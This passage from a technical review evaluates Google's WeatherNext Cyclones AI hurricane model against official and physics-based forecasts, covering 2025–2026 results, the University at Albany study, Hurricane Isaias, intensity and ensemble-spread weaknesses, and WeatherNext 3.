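| 12 knots | 12 knots | 0.5 | 10.4 knots |
| 12 knots | 12 knots | 0.9 | 11.7 knots |
| 100 km | 60 km | 0.8 | 76 km |

In the first case, the two forecasts often err in different directions, so averaging them helps considerably. In the second, they mostly make the same mistakes, so adding the model helps little. In the last case, the new model greatly improves the consensus, but forecasters would do even better using it alone.

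The East Pacific track results for 2025 resemble that last case. At three days, the average error was 120 km for the NHC's TVCE consensus and 84 km for Google's model. Weighting Google's model equally with far less accurate models would waste some of its accuracy. A corrected consensus, which weights models by their past performance, should do better, but it needs enough past forecasts to set the weights.

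A consensus has more to gain from Google's model on intensity. The model was slightly less accurate than the best consensus aids in the East Pacific at three days, but it infers a storm's strength from weather patterns, while HAFS simulates the storm's core, so the two probably make somewhat different mistakes. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, the NHC planned to review the models in its consensus aids before the 2026 season.

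### The 2026 season

Google increased the live ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 for 2026. It had also introduced WeatherNext 2, a model closely related to WeatherNext Cyclones that also uses and predicts winds 100 metres above the ground. The two perform almost identically on cyclones, according to *WeatherNext 3* (2026), Google's paper on a later model. The 2026 results are therefore useful evidence about the method, even if the live forecasts did not come from the exact network that the *Nature* study tested.

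Google's model again had smaller track errors than the NHC's official forecasts in Franklin's data up to 6 September, which covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model was especially strong at four and five days, and its five-day error was up to 30% smaller, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Michael Lowry is a hurricane specialist who has advised the NHC.

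This result is limited partly because Franklin's comparison left out ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model, both strong competitors for forecasting track. It is also limited because all the hurricanes in Franklin's September figures came from the Pacific, where Google's model had also had its largest track advantage in 2025. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported for NPR that the Atlantic had no hurricane until October.

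On intensity, the model was only about as accurate as the official forecasts. The best guidance was HCCA, a consensus forecast that corrects for each model's recent biases. In the previous year, too, Google's model was clearly more accurate than human forecasters on track but not on intensity.

#### Hurricane Isaias

The first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, Isaias, struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. Physics-based models had initially predicted a landfall farther west. HurriLab, a weather technology company, compared the ensembles using the fair version of the energy score, which rewards accurate tracks and an appropriate spread. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that Google's models ranked first, followed by the AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service, with the physics-based ensembles well behind.

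Three days ahead, Google's forecasts were within a few hours of the actual landfall time, while the physics-based ensembles put landfall at least 24 hours too late. That difference could matter more than the position error to someone deciding when to evacuate.

HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, previously led the NHC's work on AI forecasts and co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so the analysis is not fully independent. It also covers only one storm, for which the physics-based ensembles had track errors more than twice the five-year average. NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that the centre's blended forecast predicted the intensity of Isaias better than WeatherNext did.

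#### Accuracy and consistency

A model's forecasts can have a small average error and still be hard to use if they keep shifting. Suppose one model predicts landfall 60 km too far west, then 60 km too far east, then 60 km too far west again, while another is always 70 km too far west. The first model has the smaller average error, but its predicted landfall moves 120 km each time, and an emergency manager following it might order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again.

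Lowry observed this problem with Hurricane Lowell, which passed near Hawaii in September 2026. Google's model had much lower track errors than any other forecast, including the NHC's, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones. NHC forecasters give up some accuracy to avoid such swings, changing their track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real.

Comparisons of average error therefore leave out part of what human forecasters contribute. The results also don't compare AI with human judgement alone, because the official forecast combines judgement with models, which by 2025 included Google's.

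### The University at Albany study

The largest outside test comes from the University at Albany. It began as a project in a graduate class taught by the atmospheric scientist Brian Tang and became a paper in *Geophysical Research Letters*. The team compared the model's forecasts with what happened to 385 tropical cyclones worldwide between June 2022 and May 2026, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

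The model was more accurate overall than NOAA's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days. Beyond one day, it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. The test covers four years and every season in both hemispheres, so a single unusual year can't dominate the results. A team outside Google and the agencies that helped with the *Nature* study ran the test.

The worldwide sample could fill one of that study's main gaps, the lack of any comparison with HAFS outside the Atlantic and East Pacific. But the news report does not say how many of the 385 storms had forecasts from both models, so the comparison with NOAA may cover fewer storms.

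#### Were the storms in the training data?

The three released versions of WeatherNext Cyclones were trained on data ending in 2022, 2023 and 2024, all of which included the storms of 2022. Any of them would therefore have had an advantage on the first seven months of the Albany period.

商傳媒 does not state which version the team used, or whether Google supplied another one whose training ended in 2021. The choice affects more than the 2022 storms:

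| Version used for past storms | Period that overlaps with training |
|---|---|
| Training data ending in 2021, then a new version each year | None |
| Released versions, matched to each year from 2023 | June to December 2022 |
| Version ending in 2022 for the whole period | June to December 2022 |
| Version ending in 2024 for the whole period | June 2022 to December 2024 |

If only the 2022 storms overlapped, the effect would probably be modest. Suppose they made up a sixth of the sample, and the model's error was 40% smaller than a rival's for those storms but 20% smaller for the rest. If the rival's average error was the same in both groups, the overall advantage would be about 23%, close to the true 20%. Using the 2024 version throughout would be much more serious, because almost two-thirds of the period would overlap.

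In live forecasts in 2025, the model predicted storm tracks more accurately than NOAA's hurricane models, and it could not have trained on those storms. This is good evidence that overlap between the training data and the test storms can't explain its whole advantage. Separate results for each year would show whether the Albany team's average depends on the earlier years.

#### Why the first day is different

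Human forecasters have their greatest advantage in the first day of a forecast. They know the storm's latest position and strength and can examine satellite images and aircraft measurements as they arrive. Google's model starts from an older analysis, and interpolation can't give its network data on a sudden change in the eyewall.

The NHC's 2025 results show the same pattern for intensity. At 12 hours in the Atlantic, the official forecast's error was 6.1 knots and the AI model's was 7.1. By two days, the AI model was slightly more accurate. For track, however, the AI model was slightly more accurate than the Atlantic forecasters even at 12 hours, so the human advantage in the first day does not hold for every measure and basin.

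#### Peak strength

The Albany team found that the model often underestimates a storm's maximum strength. This matters because damage rises steeply with wind speed, and a model can forecast a storm's peak poorly even if its average error over the storm's life is low.

If the team scored the ensemble mean, part of the problem may come from averaging members that peak at different times. Here is an invented example:

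| Forecast | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Highest wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 130 | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| Member B | 100 | 130 | 100 | 130 |
| Member C | 100 | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Mean | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Every member predicts a peak of 130 knots, but the mean never exceeds 110. A forecaster can avoid this by taking each member's peak before averaging. That would not help if the individual members were also too weak.

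ECMWF's researchers found that the live model's forecasts of rapid intensification fell 23 knots short, which suggests that timing is not the only cause. The most intense hurricanes are also rare in the training records, so the network has few examples of how strong a storm can become.

#### A range that is too narrow

The team also found that the probability forecasts from the model's ensemble covered too narrow a range, so real storms fell outside it more often than they should have.

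Forecasts that are both too low and too narrowly spread can badly understate the chance of an extreme storm. Suppose the real chances of different wind speeds follow a bell curve centred on 115 knots with a standard deviation of 15, while the model's curve is centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 10. The real chance of a Category 5 hurricane, with winds of at least 137 knots, would be about 7%, but the model would give it about 0.3%. These two seemingly small errors would make the model understate the risk by a factor of about 20.

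This finding and the *Nature* study can both be right, although the study reported that WeatherNext's wind probabilities were more reliable than those of ENS. The study tested forecasts of the chance that winds of 34, 50 or 64 knots would reach a place, and a model can predict those well while underestimating the chance of 140-knot winds in the core. WeatherNext's probabilities can also be more reliable than those of ENS without being perfectly reliable. The Albany result agrees with the outside test by Chalumeau and colleagues, who found too little spread in the winds forecast by a related model.

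#### Differences between basins

Performance also varied from one ocean to another, whereas the *Nature* study had described WeatherNext's gains as mostly uniform. The Albany finding suggests that the worldwide average may not apply to every coast.

What the variation means depends on how the team measured it. A larger error may reflect harder storms instead of a weaker model. The NHC's 2025 figures for three-day intensity forecasts illustrate the difference:

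| Basin | Google's model | Simple statistical forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 14.6 knots | 31.0 knots | 53% |
| East Pacific | 12.9 knots | 19.3 knots | 33% |

The model's error was smaller in the East Pacific than in the Atlantic, but its skill was greater in the Atlantic, where the storms were much harder to predict. For a forecaster choosing between models, the most useful figure would be WeatherNext's advantage over the best alternative model in each basin.

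#### Rapid intensification

The Albany results were more encouraging for rapid intensification, where the model's forecasts were at least as reliable as those of existing tools and had fewer false alarms. This supports the *Nature* study's claim that WeatherNext often raised fewer false alarms while catching the same share of events.

One of the study's referees had independently reached a similar conclusion. The referee wrote in the review file that, in an evaluation with research colleagues, the live forecasts gave better probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification than existing models. The referee gave no figures, so this is supporting evidence rather than a separate measurement.

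A model can give better warnings of rapid intensification and still underestimate a storm's peak winds. If a storm strengthens from 70 to 130 knots in a day and the model predicts 105, the forecast is right about rapid intensification but 25 knots too low. Tang advised forecasters to treat the model as an aid and learn its weaknesses, so that they know when to rely on it and when to trust their own judgement.

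### Other ways to improve AI intensity forecasts

Google's approach is no longer the only successful way to forecast cyclone intensity with an AI weather model. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model forecast intensity less accurately than a simple statistical forecast, but the AIFS-TC correction brought its average intensity error close to that of Google's live model.

That result came from tests on past storms, and the correction applied only to ECMWF's single AI forecast. Lowry warned that ECMWF's AI ensemble, which forecasters find more useful, would still underestimate hurricanes' strength during the 2026 season. ECMWF was working on extending the correction to the ensemble. AIFS-TC is a promising rival, but it won't be a proven replacement until that work is done and the system has run through a live season.

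A test on the western North Pacific suggests that Google's weather maps contain information that its tracking system misses. *TC-Next* (Wang, 2026) describes an AI system that combines weather forecasts with infrared satellite images to predict storms up to 24 hours ahead. The system was trained on forecasts from GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, but not on any from WeatherNext Cyclones. When it used WeatherNext's maps for the 2025 season, its average intensity error was lower than that of WeatherNext's own storm output at every lead time, and its track error was similar or lower.

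The satellite images gave TC-Next an advantage, since WeatherNext doesn't use them directly. But in Wang's tests, the images improved intensity forecasts only at the longer lead times, so they probably don't explain all of the gain. The comparison used single forecasts and stopped at one day, so it doesn't test WeatherNext's ensemble results at three to five days. It indicates that forecasts for the first day, where human forecasters are still strongest, can be improved.

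### WeatherNext 3

In September 2026, Google published results for WeatherNext 3, a larger model that also uses raw weather observations. Weather Lab was showing experimental 64-member forecasts from it that month. These forecasts are separate from those in the *Nature* study, so good results for the new model would not show that the older one was better than reported.

*WeatherNext 3* compares the model with WeatherNext 2 on storms worldwide, using the *Nature* study's scoring rules. The newer model's average track and intensity errors were consistently lower, but by fairly small amounts. Its wind-size forecasts improved more, especially one to three days ahead.

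Although the new model was more accurate on average, its ensemble tended to have even less spread than its predecessor's for both intensity and wind size. The Albany team found the same kind of weakness in WeatherNext Cyclones. The new model's developers suggest that its larger network may have overfitted the storm records, learning details of past cyclones that do not carry over to new ones.
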